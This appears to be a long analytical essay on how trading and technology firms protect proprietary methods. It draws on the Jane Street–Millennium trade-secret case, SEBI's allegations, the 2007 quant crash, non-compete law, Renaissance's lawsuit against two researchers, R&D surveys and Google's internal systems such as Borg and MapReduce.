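Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how a trading firm builds an edge, even with its key details redacted. Jane Street began researching the market in question in 2018, and its researchers found a pattern so counterintuitive that colleagues doubted it. In 2023 the firm tested the pattern by making trades mainly to learn how the market would respond. The traders described some of these experiments as expensive. They used the results to develop rules for recognizing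 the right market conditions and models to trigger trades during the day. The team grew from five people to about twenty-five.

A rival with the finished rules would avoid nearly all of this cost. Even learning that the opportunity existed would help a rival work out where to look. According to Jane Street, Schadewald once suggested leaving the strategy's profits out of the firm's internal records so that colleagues wouldn't notice how large they were.

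Jane Street redacted the strategy's profit figures. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024) called it a billion-dollar strategy, and press reports during the case put its 2023 profit at about $1 billion. Jane Street said profits multiplied in the second half of 2023 and stayed at the new level until mid-February 2024.

Schadewald gave notice on February 5 and Spottiswood resigned on February 23. Neither had signed a non-compete clause. Jane Street said that its profits from the strategy fell by 50 percent in March, and that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. It also said that a new participant had entered the market and was placing orders that mirrored Jane Street's.

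The traders denied Jane Street's allegations. In a statement described in Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Schadewald said that he and Spottiswood could not have cost Jane Street more than $150 million between February and March, because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He suggested that Jane Street's own risk-taking was to blame, saying it exposed the firm to very large losses when the market moved sharply, whereas Millennium limited how much his team could lose in a day. Spottiswood said he relied on general skill, public information and what he knew before joining Jane Street.

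Millennium and the traders also countersued. As Bloomberg reported in May 2024, Millennium said it had traded in the same market for years. The two traders claimed credit for building Jane Street's business there and said they had relied on experience, not secret algorithms.

The 50 percent drop is close to the 53 percent that Kyle's model predicts when one equally informed rival arrives, but the $4 million does not fit the model. In the model, the newcomer gains nearly as much as the first firm loses, so a $150 million loss at Jane Street should have come with a gain of about $133 million at Millennium.

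Competition could have eliminated the profit instead of moving it from one firm to the other, because when two firms bid for the same options, the sellers benefit. But a small team trading under daily loss limits would then have had to move prices across a large market while making almost nothing for itself. That is possible, but it seems more likely that something else caused much of the decline. Publicity from the lawsuit cannot have been the cause, because the drop came first. Ordinary variation could have been the cause, since a strategy that earned $1 billion in one year may still have a bad month in the next.

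The court never ruled on any of this. Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to stop Millennium from using the disputed strategy, reasoning that money could compensate Jane Street for any harm, and he doubted that Jane Street had secrets to protect. He gave Jane Street until May 23 to specify in writing what the traders had taken. Its lawyer said that showing this document to the defendants would be devastating because they were currently competing with the firm, and the judge temporarily restricted it to the court and outside lawyers. The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms.

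Jane Street's conduct is the case's main evidence that being copied is expensive. The firm had never sued a former employee before, and to stop two people from using the strategy, it took a considerable risk of exposing it. A 50 percent loss is plausible, but nobody outside the case has been able to check it.

### The Indian options market

Jane Street did not even want to reveal which country the strategy involved. Its lawyer told the court that naming the country would lead others to analyze the strategy in detail. At the same hearing, on April 19, 2024, the defendants' lawyers accidentally revealed that the strategy involved options in India.

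India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), later said it began examining Jane Street's trades after press reports about the lawsuit. On July 3, 2025, SEBI accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank stocks. It barred Jane Street from the market and ordered it to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about $550 million at the time), which SEBI regarded as unlawful gains.

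The accusation concerns days when options on the index expired. The index's closing value on such a day determines what each option pays. Kansal's *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* describes the pattern that SEBI alleged on 18 of these days between January 2023 and March 2025. In the morning, Jane Street bought bank stocks and futures heavily, often above the last traded price, which pushed the index up. Meanwhile, it built a much larger position in options that would profit if the index fell. Later in the day, it sold the stocks and futures, which pushed the index back down before the options expired.

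Such a scheme loses money on the stocks, because the firm buys them at high prices and sells them at low ones, but it can still be very profitable if the options position is large enough. If the firm loses $10 million on the stocks but the fall in the index adds $100 million to the value of its options, it makes $90 million overall. SEBI said that Jane Street's trades often made up more than a fifth of the value traded in individual bank stocks during the morning. It also said that on several days the firm accounted for all of the index's upward movement, while everyone else's trading pushed the index down.

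Jane Street denies manipulating the market and told its staff in July 2025 that the trades were basic index arbitrage. This is a serious alternative explanation, because when options imply a lower value for the index than the stocks do, an arbitrageur would normally buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one. The dispute is therefore about the size, direction and timing of the trades, and whether the firm's orders moved the index or responded to it.

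Jane Street appealed in September 2025, complaining that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defense (Business Today, *Jane Street vs Sebi*, 2026). A year later, it told the tribunal that surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). In October 2026, its lawyer argued that the bank stocks had risen or fallen regardless of the firm's trading, and had sometimes risen while it was selling (Bloomberg, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026).

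The tribunal has not yet ruled on the accusation itself. On October 21, 2026 it finished hearing arguments about whether SEBI must hand over more trading records, including details of who was on the other side of Jane Street's trades, and reserved its order. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported SEBI's reply that those details were irrelevant, because it had not accused anyone of colluding with the firm, and that its investigation was still under way. SEBI lifted the trading ban in July 2025 after Jane Street deposited the money, but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

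This makes it hard to say how much of the Indian profit came from technology. If SEBI is right, some of it came from having enough money to move an index, not from a better algorithm. But the alleged gains of 48.4 billion rupees are only about 13 percent of the roughly 365 billion that, by SEBI's count, Jane Street earned in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The rest could reflect excellent prediction, a young market with many inexperienced traders, or the judgment of people like Schadewald. It is also unclear whether the strategy in the lawsuit was the trading that SEBI objected to, because Jane Street redacted the details that would show this.

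SEBI's total of more than $4 billion over 27 months also casts some doubt on how long the damage from the traders' departure lasted. If Jane Street earned anything like $1 billion in India in 2023, it must have earned considerably more per month afterward, even with Millennium in the market.

### August 2007: many funds with the same positions

A trading strategy can become crowded without anyone stealing it, because researchers who study the same price data with similar methods often find the same patterns. Secrecy doesn't protect a firm against this. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, showed how crowding can shrink profits over time and how a sudden forced sale by one fund can cause losses at the others.

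A trader following one simple strategy buys the stocks that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best, expecting some of the movement to reverse. In a simulation, this strategy earned an average of 1.38 percent a day before trading costs in 1995, but only 0.13 percent in 2007. Competition probably caused much of the decline, although the simulation cannot separate its effect from that of other market changes, such as the move to pricing stocks in cents instead of fractions of a dollar.

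Funds could make up for thinner profits by borrowing more. At a return of 0.13 percent a day, a fund needs positions more than ten times as large to earn what it once earned on the same capital. Borrowing more works as long as the funds do not all need to sell at once.

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative stock funds lost heavily within a few days, while the overall stock market at first showed little sign of trouble. A strategy simulated by Khandani and Lo lost 1.2 percent on Tuesday, 2.8 percent on Wednesday and 2.9 percent on Thursday. They estimated that a fund using the strategy with eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital would have lost about a quarter of its capital in those three days. On Friday, the same fund would have gained almost 24 percent.

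Their explanation is that one or more large funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. To close its positions, a fund sells the stocks it owns and buys back the ones it has sold short. These trades move prices against every other fund with the same positions. Those funds then have to reduce their own borrowing, so they make the same trades and push prices further. A fund that sold on Thursday missed the recovery on Friday, when funds that had held on regained most of their losses.

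Khandani and Lo inferred this from the simulation and public information, without seeing the funds' actual trades, but it explains well why prices moved so sharply against one type of strategy and then came back. It also adds a cost for the owner of a trading algorithm that Kyle's model leaves out. A competitor with the same signals takes part of the profit in ordinary months and can also cause a sudden loss when it has problems.

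### Selling liquidity and keeping the algorithms

Proprietary trading firms sell liquidity to outsiders, meaning the ability to buy or sell quickly at a reasonable price. A pension fund selling a million shares pays for this through the spread, but never sees the algorithm that set the price. The firm sells the output of its technology and keeps the technology in-house. Competitors can learn a little from the prices a firm posts, but much less than they would from its code.

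Non-bank trading firms earned $114 billion in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich, reported in Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). They earned $30.2 billion from market making and $84.3 billion from trading and investing their own capital. Banks earned more from trading, $260.7 billion, but their revenue grew by only 13 percent.

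Jane Street had $39.6 billion of net trading revenue in 2025, Anirban Sen reported for Reuters. Its nearest competitors among trading firms, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, had a little over $12 billion each. Jane Street has about 3,500 employees, so its revenue was roughly $11 million per employee. Its trading revenue was 11 percent higher than JPMorgan's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

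Some of that revenue has little to do with trading technology. Jane Street owns stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, and counts increases in their value as trading revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) put the gain from private investments at about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, most of it from Anthropic. That was about 12 percent of the quarter's trading revenue. The firm also runs a hedge-fund-like operation that holds positions for weeks or months.

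Jane Street's 2026 results show how much these longer bets can matter. The firm earned a record $16.1 billion in the first quarter, then lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about ten years, according to *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Part of the loss came from an investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI stocks with borrowed money and had to sell most of its holdings when they fell. Jane Street also lost money on Asian stocks unrelated to AI. These losses don't appear to reflect a failure of high-speed market making, but they make the firm's total revenue a poor measure of what its algorithms earn.

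Even with the July loss, Jane Street's revenue in the 12 months to mid-August was above $40 billion. (华尔街见闻's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, from another Chinese news site, gives that figure for 2026 alone, which seems too high because Jane Street would have needed nearly $39 billion from the second quarter and the first half of August.) Citadel Securities had net trading revenue of more than $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

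Jane Street has financed its growth without selling ownership to outsiders. Sen notes that this lets it take larger positions and hold them through bad periods, since no outside investors can ask for their money back. It borrows heavily, but as at Renaissance, the lenders take no share of the profit.

But lenders want to know how a borrower is doing. Jane Street had to tell prospective lenders about its July loss while it was negotiating new debt, and the news soon reached the press. The debt was part of a refinancing of about $14.6 billion that would replace public bonds and loans with borrowing from private investors. 华尔街见闻 reported that the firm was willing to pay noticeably more to borrow privately so that it could disclose less to the public.

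## How firms keep technology secret, and how often it works

Jane Street's lenders need to know about its finances, but neither they nor anyone else outside the firm needs to see its algorithms as long as it only uses them in-house. A customer who buys a machine can take it apart, and a licensee who receives code can read it, whereas someone who trades with Jane Street sees only a price and a quantity.

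A firm's results reveal little about its method when many methods could have produced them. A rival that notices Medallion buying a stock doesn't know whether the fund is acting on a pattern in the stock's price, a large order from another trader or sunny weather in Paris. According to Bloomberg, the fund runs dozens of strategies together as one system, with several million lines of code, so a single purchase may reflect many predictions.

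Selling a technology also gives more firms the chance to leak it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each firm with the technology has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in any year. An owner that keeps it in-house has an 82 percent chance of still having a secret after ten years. If the owner licenses it to 50 other firms, the chance that it stays secret through even the first year is about 36 percent. The problem is real because suing a careless licensee cannot make the information secret again.

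### What trade-secret law protects

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and cannot readily learn it by proper means. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, as Jorda explains in *Trade Secrets and Trade-Secret Licensing*. Confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on access help to meet this requirement. A firm that leaves its code where any visitor can read it may have no case against someone who copies it.

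Trade secret law forbids stealing a secret or breaking a promise to keep it, but it does not give the owner a monopoly. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a rival may take apart a product it has lawfully bought, or arrive at the same idea through its own research. A patent can stop even someone who made the invention independently, but the patent holder has to publish the invention, and the protection eventually expires.

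Keeping technology in-house largely removes the danger of reverse engineering, but rivals can still discover the same thing independently, which is a constant threat in trading. One early signal used by Renaissance's Medallion fund came from a 15-minute gap between the closing times of two related markets, and it made money only for a while. During the losses of August 2007, Renaissance's rivals turned out to share about a quarter of its positions, according to *Bitter Lawsuits. Epic Meltdowns. Vicious Arguments. Jim Simons' Renaissance Made Him Billions* (Zuckerman, 2019). Simons told investors in the firm's equities fund that month that other hedge funds undoubtedly had some of the same signals. Renaissance had no legal claim against those funds unless they had taken the signals from it.

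### How secrets get out

Firms reveal some information through their visible behavior. If a large order to sell at $15 is waiting on an exchange while the stock trades at $15.05, everyone can see that someone wants to sell heavily at $15. The MIT finance professor Andrew Lo explained to Teitelbaum that another fund could sell short at $15.01 and profit when the price fell. To prevent this, traders split their orders and use systems that match buyers and sellers anonymously.

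Large US investment managers also have to publish their stock holdings every quarter. In June 2007, four of Renaissance's ten largest holdings were also among the ten largest at AQR, a rival firm. Rivals can learn something from a quarterly list about a fund that holds stocks for months, but very little about one that trades as fast as Medallion.

Competitors can also learn where to look from a firm's high profits. Sofka notes in *Protecting knowledge* that more visible firms are more vulnerable to imitation. The only good defense is to stay private and say little about earnings.

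Suppliers also learn some of what a firm keeps secret. The banks that lent to Renaissance's Medallion fund, including Deutsche Bank and Barclays, had to know enough about its positions to demand more collateral when those positions lost value. A firm can bind its suppliers to secrecy by contract, or divide its business among several of them so that none sees everything. It can also make more of what it needs in-house. Renaissance wrote its own programming language, although it seems to have done so because existing ones didn't suit its models.

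Firms sometimes give secrets away in their own publications. Scientists like to publish, so letting them do so makes them easier to hire. But Google's research papers on its internal systems gave outsiders enough detail to build their own versions. A firm can delay its papers until the work has lost most of its value, or disclose only findings that were never worth much, such as Renaissance's Paris weather signal.

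Departing employees are the hardest to guard against because they carry the knowledge in their heads. A confidentiality agreement can forbid them to use it, and Jane Street's agreement explicitly continues after an employee leaves. But a former employer may find it very hard to prove that someone is using a particular secret rather than general skill. Many firms would rather keep the person from working for a competitor.

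### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for some period after leaving. In trading, a fairly short period can be enough to protect a secret. If a signal loses half its value every year, it is worth about 30 percent of its original value by the time a trader has waited 21 months to join a rival, and about 6 percent after four years.

The United States has no national rule on noncompete clauses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a ban on nearly all of them in January 2023 and issued it in May 2024, but a federal court ruled that the agency lacked the authority and blocked enforcement. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. In February 2026 it removed the ban from its regulations through *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), which also undid two other rules.

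State law therefore decides the matter, and states have been moving in opposite directions. Washington will void nearly all non-competes from June 30, 2027, including those already signed. Cooley's *What Employers Should Know About Washington's New Ban on Noncompete Agreements* (2026) lists it with California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma. WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits professionals, also counts Montana and Wyoming, which makes seven states with comprehensive bans. New York, where Renaissance and Jane Street are based, is on neither list.

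By contrast, a 2025 Florida law allows non-competes of up to four years for employees who earn at least twice the median wage in their county. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund firm Citadel, had pushed for the law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a Florida employer can keep someone on paid leave for the whole non-compete period without paying bonuses, which often make up most of a trader's income. Earlier that year, Citadel had extended the non-competes of some portfolio managers to 21 months.

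Congress could still pass a national rule on non-competes, but the latest proposal would not affect many people who know a trading firm's secrets, because it would ban non-competes only for workers earning under $100,000 (McGreevy, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul workplace rules*, 2026).

Where non-competes are illegal, employers can still use confidentiality agreements, which even Washington's ban allows. Deferred pay that employees lose if they join a rival is a less certain substitute, because Washington also bans agreements that make people repay or forfeit compensation for taking another job. Some firms choose not to use non-competes. Jane Street is well known for this, according to The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* (2025).

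### Renaissance and the two researchers who left

Renaissance is very secretive toward outsiders but open among its own researchers. Simons said in a 2010 speech at MIT that the firm made sure everyone knew what everyone else was doing. Researchers meet every Tuesday to discuss ideas. Teams have their own areas, but in practice anyone can work on anything. Simons told Teitelbaum that the firm encourages new employees to read its computer files on past strategies, including the ones that failed.

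Giving researchers access to the whole system helps them build on each other's work and avoid repeating old mistakes. It also lets someone who stays only a year or two learn a great deal. A more cautious firm would show each researcher only one part, but then fewer people could notice that an idea from one part would improve another.

Renaissance relies heavily on giving employees reasons to stay. It defers a quarter of each employee's pay and invests it in Medallion for four years. After four years, someone on a steady salary has about a full year's pay locked in the fund, before counting any gains. All employees, including the cleaning staff, receive a share of the profits, and in 2007 between 80 and 85 employees owned the firm.

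The firm also preferred to hire scientists with no experience in finance, who presumably had fewer contacts at rival funds. Turnover has been low, and Bloomberg found that the scientists who left mostly went into academia or philanthropy, where they were no threat to Medallion.

Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn were exceptions. Both had physics doctorates from MIT and joined Renaissance in 2001. Nick Patterson, a senior researcher, had opposed hiring Belopolsky because Belopolsky had recently worked on Wall Street and changed jobs often. In 2003 the two left for Millennium, which Jane Street sued two decades later. Millennium offered them good bonuses and a large part of the profits they personally generated. Shared pay like Renaissance's is probably least attractive to people who think they contribute more than their share.

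The two had signed confidentiality agreements but refused to sign non-competes. Zuckerman writes that they felt the firm had tried to slip the non-competes past them in a pile of other papers. He says they quit, while Teitelbaum wrote that Renaissance fired them for refusing to sign. Simons demanded that Millennium's founder, Israel Englander, dismiss them, and Englander asked for proof that they had taken anything. Renaissance sued all three parties in December 2003.

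The researchers said they relied on open-source software and academic papers. But an independent expert concluded that they used much of the same source code as Medallion and a similar model for measuring the price impact of their own trades. They also had a strategy called "Henry's signal", which was similar to one of the same name that Simons's partner Henry Laufer had developed at Renaissance. Meanwhile, they earned about $100 million at Millennium.

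Millennium settled in June 2007. It paid Renaissance $20 million and fired the two researchers, who reached their own confidential settlement in 2008, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), by Renaissance's law firm, Cravath. Some people at Renaissance were angry that Millennium had paid so much less than the researchers had made, and that the researchers would be free to trade again after a few years. Simons was relieved and hoped the case would warn others against leaving.

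Medallion's results show no obvious damage. The fund had roughly $5 billion in assets and gained 44 percent in 2006, so it earned more than $2 billion that year. If the researchers' $100 million came in evenly over four years, the yearly amount was about 1 percent of that. Copying can destroy more profit than the copier earns, so Medallion may have lost more, but the loss cannot have been very large. Englander privately suspected that Simons worried more about further departures than about theft, and these figures make that quite plausible.

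The lawsuit caused another leak. The two researchers said in their defense that Renaissance had broken securities laws and encouraged them to help, and Renaissance tried to keep these allegations out of the case. Judge Ira Gammerman refused to exclude them on July 19, 2007, a month after Millennium had settled. His heavily redacted order still described three strategies. According to Burton and Teitelbaum's Bloomberg article, reprinted in *Algorithm wars* (2007), Volfbeyn said his superiors had asked him to write an algorithm to uncover confidential information in POSIT, an anonymous order-matching system. He refused, and a colleague took over. By his account, Renaissance used the strategy until POSIT's operator took measures that forced the firm to abandon it. The other two strategies involved swaps and the record of waiting orders on stock exchanges. Renaissance denied wrongdoing and called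 the allegations a smokescreen.

A firm that sues over a trade secret has to describe the secret to show that someone took it, and the defendants can demand much more information. In Jane Street's case against Millennium, a hearing revealed that the strategy involved India. Millennium later tried and failed to find out how much eight senior officers were paid (Claims Journal, 2024). Courts can limit who sees the evidence, but the surest way for a firm to stop the disclosures is to settle.

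Quantlab, a high-frequency trading firm in Houston, went to trial over its algorithms. In 2015 a jury found that a mathematician and a lawyer had violated its trade-secret rights, and awarded the firm $12.2 million. The Texas Lawbook reported that an appeals court upheld the award after about a decade of litigation, which an FBI investigation had interrupted. Ten years is so long in high-frequency trading that a firm in that position may get some money but has little hope of regaining its lead.

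### What research managers say

Lawsuits cover only secrets that somebody thought worth suing over. Two large surveys of American manufacturers give a broader view of how firms protect new technology.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how well patents, secrecy and other methods protected new products and processes. In most industries other than drugs, the executives did not consider patents one of the main ways to profit from an invention. Each executive described what was typical in the industry, not at their own company. This made people more willing to answer because they didn't have to reveal their employer's practices, but executives in the same industry often disagreed. The sample excluded companies without publicly traded securities, so it underrepresented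 start-ups.

In a 1994 survey reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked managers at research laboratories what share of their innovations over the previous three years each method had effectively protected. Managers chose from five ranges, from "less than 10%" to "greater than 90%". Of the 3,240 laboratories contacted, 1,478 replied, a response rate of 54 percent after excluding labs that should not have been on the list.

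Patents ranked last in most industries as a way to protect technology, while secrecy and lead time (the advantage of being first) ranked highest. Secrecy was commonly the leading method for processes, including in chemicals and semiconductors. The methods used for products varied more. Makers of semiconductors, machine tools and aerospace equipment relied on both secrecy and lead time, while makers of computers, steel and cars relied mainly on lead time. This is roughly what we would expect if processes are easier to hide than products.

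More surprisingly, secrecy had become much more important for products than in the earlier survey. Firms may have kept products secret until launch and then switched to patents or marketing, a sequence Cohen and colleagues describe. Some of the change could also come from the survey itself, because the researchers changed its wording and scale.

Most firms did not depend on secrecy alone. In a typical industry, the percentages of innovations that each method protected effectively added up to between 200 and 300, so the average innovation had two or three effective protections. But these percentages don't account for how valuable each innovation is. A firm that protects nine inventions out of ten could still lose most of its profit if the tenth is the valuable one.

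Later data are consistent with this but less detailed. Lab Manager's *U.S.-located businesses report on how important protecting intangible assets is to successful commerce* describes a survey covering 2008 in which businesses ranked trademarks and trade secrets above copyrights and patents in importance. This ranking doesn't show how well firms keep secrets, since a firm can consider secrecy very important and still fail to maintain it.

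None of this evidence measures how long a secret lasts. The two older surveys are also limited to manufacturing, so they don't cover trading or computing services. And managers can't report leaks they didn't notice.

### The secrets that did not last

The Medallion fund is famous because it has earned so much for so long. A trading firm whose best algorithm leaked after a year would probably have closed or turned to something else, and nobody would have written a book about it. Firms that kept their secrets but earned little from them are just as obscure. Looking only at the famous cases makes secrecy seem more reliable and more profitable than it usually is.

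Suppose 1,000 firms each have a valuable secret and a 10 percent chance of losing it in any year. Half of the secrets are gone within seven years, and after 20 years about 120 firms still have theirs. Those firms were simply lucky, but anyone who studied them might credit their pay policies or their choice of employees.

Now suppose that half of the firms are careful and have a 5 percent risk each year, while the other half are careless and have a 20 percent risk. After 20 years about 185 secrets remain, and nearly all of them belong to careful firms. In this case the survivors' methods did work. To tell the two situations apart, we would need to know what the failed firms did, which few people have recorded. Renaissance's deferred pay is a sensible way to keep people from leaving, but we can't tell from one successful firm how much difference it made.

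Evidence from lawsuits is biased in a different way. It covers cases where secrecy failed, but mostly those in which an identifiable person took a valuable secret to an identifiable rival. A firm has nobody to sue when a competitor makes the same discovery on its own, so departing employees probably account for a smaller share of lost secrets than court cases suggest.

Medallion has relied on a changing set of secrets for more than 30 years, rather than a single one. Its signals can fade, and Renaissance keeps looking for new ones. Brown said in 2013 that the firm had about 90 PhDs and 10,000 processors searching for them all day. Robert Frey, who worked there until 2004, recalled a constant fear that somebody else would get there first. Each secret may give the firm only a temporary lead, so its long record probably owes as much to continued research as to secrecy.

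## Lower costs for the owner's own business: Google's internal systems

Google profited from its technology indirectly, by running search and advertising on software that made the work cheaper and faster, whereas a trading firm profits directly by making better trades than other firms. In the early 2000s, Google wrote its own systems for storing data and running programs on thousands of inexpensive computers. It published detailed papers about several of them but kept the code private, so for years other companies could read about the software but not buy it.

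### What the systems did

| System | Purpose | In use at Google | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google File System | Stores very large files across many machines | By 2003 | 2003 |
| MapReduce | Divides a large computation among many machines | 2003 | 2004 |
| Borg | Decides which machines run which programs | 2004 | 2015 |
| Bigtable | Stores and looks up records in very large tables | 2005 | 2006 |

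Google built its data centers from cheap PCs and accepted that many would break. Google engineer Jeff Dean writes in *The Rise of Cloud Computing Systems* that a new cluster around 2006 typically had about 1,000 machine failures in its first year.

The Google File System (GFS) keeps data safe when machines fail. It cuts each file into chunks of 64 megabytes and normally stores each chunk on three machines, while a master machine tracks where the chunks are. If one machine fails, the system makes new copies from the other two. Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung reported in *The Google File System* (2003) that the largest installations had more than 1,000 machines and 300 terabytes of disk space.

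MapReduce lets a programmer use a whole cluster of computers by writing two short functions. To build a search index, the "map" function reads each web page and lists every word with the page's number. If page 1 contains "cheap flights" and page 2 contains "cheap hotels", the list has an entry for "cheap" from each page. The "reduce" function then gathers the entries for each word, so a search for "cheap" can find pages 1 and 2 without rereading them.

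MapReduce divides this work among the machines and reruns any work that a failed machine didn't finish. Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, tested it by sorting about a terabyte of data. When they killed 200 of the 1,746 worker processes partway through, the job took only 5 percent longer.

Bigtable holds data that programs need to look up or change quickly. In a table of web pages, for example, each row is a page, and the columns hold the latest and older versions of its text and the links pointing to it. Chang, Dean and colleagues report in *Bigtable* (2006) that more than sixty Google projects used it by August 2006, including Google Earth and Google Analytics.

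### How Borg fits more work onto each machine

Google's first cluster software did little more than find a machine for each program, as Brian Grant, who later worked on Borg, recalled in Software Engineering Daily's *Kubernetes Cluster Management* (2018). Babysitter ran services that never stop, such as web servers, and the Global Work Queue ran batch jobs, which process a lot of data and then finish. According to the trade publication The Next Platform, each system had its own machines, so one could run short of capacity while the other had plenty.

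Borg puts both kinds of work on the same machines. An engineer submits a job and specifies what it needs, such as two processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory for each copy of a program. Borg looks for machines that have room and meet any special requirements, then scores them and picks the best. A good choice leaves little capacity idle but unusable. For example, a machine with no free memory can't take another program, even if half of its processor is idle.

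Much of the saving comes from running other jobs on capacity that programs reserve but rarely use. Suppose a search service reserves ten cores for its busiest hour and is now using four. Borg might keep five for it, one of them as a safety margin, and give the other five to batch jobs. Every few seconds, it re-estimates how many cores the service needs. If searches surge, Borg slows the batch jobs, or stops them and runs them again later. People searching the web notice no difference, and batch jobs that already take hours finish a bit later.

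In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) measured the benefit of this sharing. They took a snapshot of 15 cells, which are groups of typically about 10,000 machines that Borg manages together. They couldn't experiment on working data centers, so they loaded the snapshot into a simulator containing Borg's real scheduling code. They removed machines until a cell's work no longer fit, which gave the smallest cell that could do the job. Then they changed the rules and measured again, running each test 11 times per cell.

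Separating high-priority work, such as search, from everything else would take 20 to 30 percent more machines in the median cell. Many other organizations did separate the two at the time, so this is a rough guide to what they could have saved. Thousands of Google's own engineers and teams share most cells, and moving only the heaviest users into cells of their own would take 20 to 150 percent more machines. Verma and colleagues also tried rounding requests for processors and memory up to the next power of two, much as a cloud provider does when it rents out machines in a few fixed sizes. That would take 30 to 50 percent more resources in the median case. (These were separate tests, so the percentages don't add up to one large saving.)

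Sharing also slows programs down. Processors in shared cells were about 3 percent slower than those in dedicated cells, but the two kinds of cell ran different programs. A fairer comparison used Borg's local agent, the one program that runs on every machine, which ran 19 percent faster in dedicated cells. This figure probably exaggerates the slowdown because it gives too much weight to lightly loaded machines. Even if every program ran 19 percent faster in dedicated cells, sharing would still require slightly fewer machines. Google would need 120 to 130 dedicated machines to replace 100 shared ones, or about 101 to 109 after allowing for their higher speed.

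### From fewer machines to higher profits

Verma and colleagues say that using machines even a few percentage points more fully can save Google millions of dollars. Whether the savings cover the cost of the engineering depends on how many machines a company has. Suppose Borg takes 50 engineers who cost $300,000 a year each, a machine costs $2,000 a year, and without Borg the company would need 125 machines for every 100 it has now. Borg would then cost $15 million a year and save $500 a year per machine, so it would pay for itself at 30,000 machines, or about three typical cells.

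A company with 1,000 machines would save $500,000, enough to pay one or two engineers. It would probably also save less per machine, because Verma and colleagues found that dividing a cell into smaller ones increases the total number of machines needed. This is an unusually pure example of Winter's point about the advantage of large firms.

Google could also spread the cost of each system over many products. Bigtable took about seven person-years before it went into use. At the same invented salary, that would cost $2.1 million, or about $35,000 for each of the sixty projects that used it in 2006. Maintenance would add to this, but sixty teams writing their own storage systems would surely have spent far more.

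The systems also saved labor. Because Borg restarts failed programs automatically, one operations engineer can look after tens of thousands of machines. Google also rewrote the software that builds its search index to use MapReduce, which shrank one part from about 3,800 lines of code to 700. A change that had taken a few months before the rewrite took a few days afterward. Faster changes may have been worth more to Google than the hardware savings, because it could try more ideas for improving its search results and deliver the good ones sooner.

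Google charged advertisers and let people search for free, so it could keep whatever it saved on each search as profit or spend it on indexing more of the web. It was soon using its internal systems heavily. In August 2004, Google ran 29,423 MapReduce jobs, which used as much machine time as about 2,550 computers running nonstop all month. In a later article, Dean and Ghemawat counted more than 10,000 different programs that Google's engineers had written for MapReduce.

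The papers do not estimate how much all this added to Google's profits. Better search ranking and a large base of advertisers may well have mattered more. But Google could hardly have offered free searches of the whole web at that scale if each one had been expensive.

### Why the systems were hard to sell

The size of Google's business explains why it built systems like Borg, but not why it didn't sell them. Companies too small to write their own would have been natural customers.

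Google's engineers wrote a lot about why they built their own systems and very little about why Google didn't sell them. Chang and colleagues said that building their own storage system gave them flexibility, and that controlling the software beneath it let them remove bottlenecks. Google's network engineers later recalled that no vendor could supply a data-center network of the size they needed at any price. The reasons for not selling mostly have to be inferred, but the papers describe several features that would have made a sale difficult.

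The systems depended on each other. Bigtable stored its files in GFS, relied on Google's cluster manager to run it, and used another internal system, Chubby, to track which machines were working. If Chubby stopped for long, so did Bigtable. MapReduce likewise needed GFS and Google's own scheduler. An outside company that wanted only Bigtable would have had to install much of Google's data center software, or Google would have had to rewrite Bigtable to work without it.

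Google's internal systems also didn't fit the software that customers already had. GFS does not support POSIX, the standard set of commands that many programs use to read and write files, so a customer would have had to change its programs. GFS also sometimes leaves duplicate records in a file. Google's engineers wrote their applications to cope with duplicates, but a paying customer would probably have reported them as a bug.

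Google controlled both GFS and the applications that used it, so if GFS handled something badly, engineers could change either one. Howard Gobioff, one of the designers of GFS, said that having built everything left them free to cheat. A company with outside customers has much less freedom, because any change to how its software behaves may break programs it has never seen. Even inside Google, Verma and colleagues found it hard to remove features of Borg that people had come to rely on.

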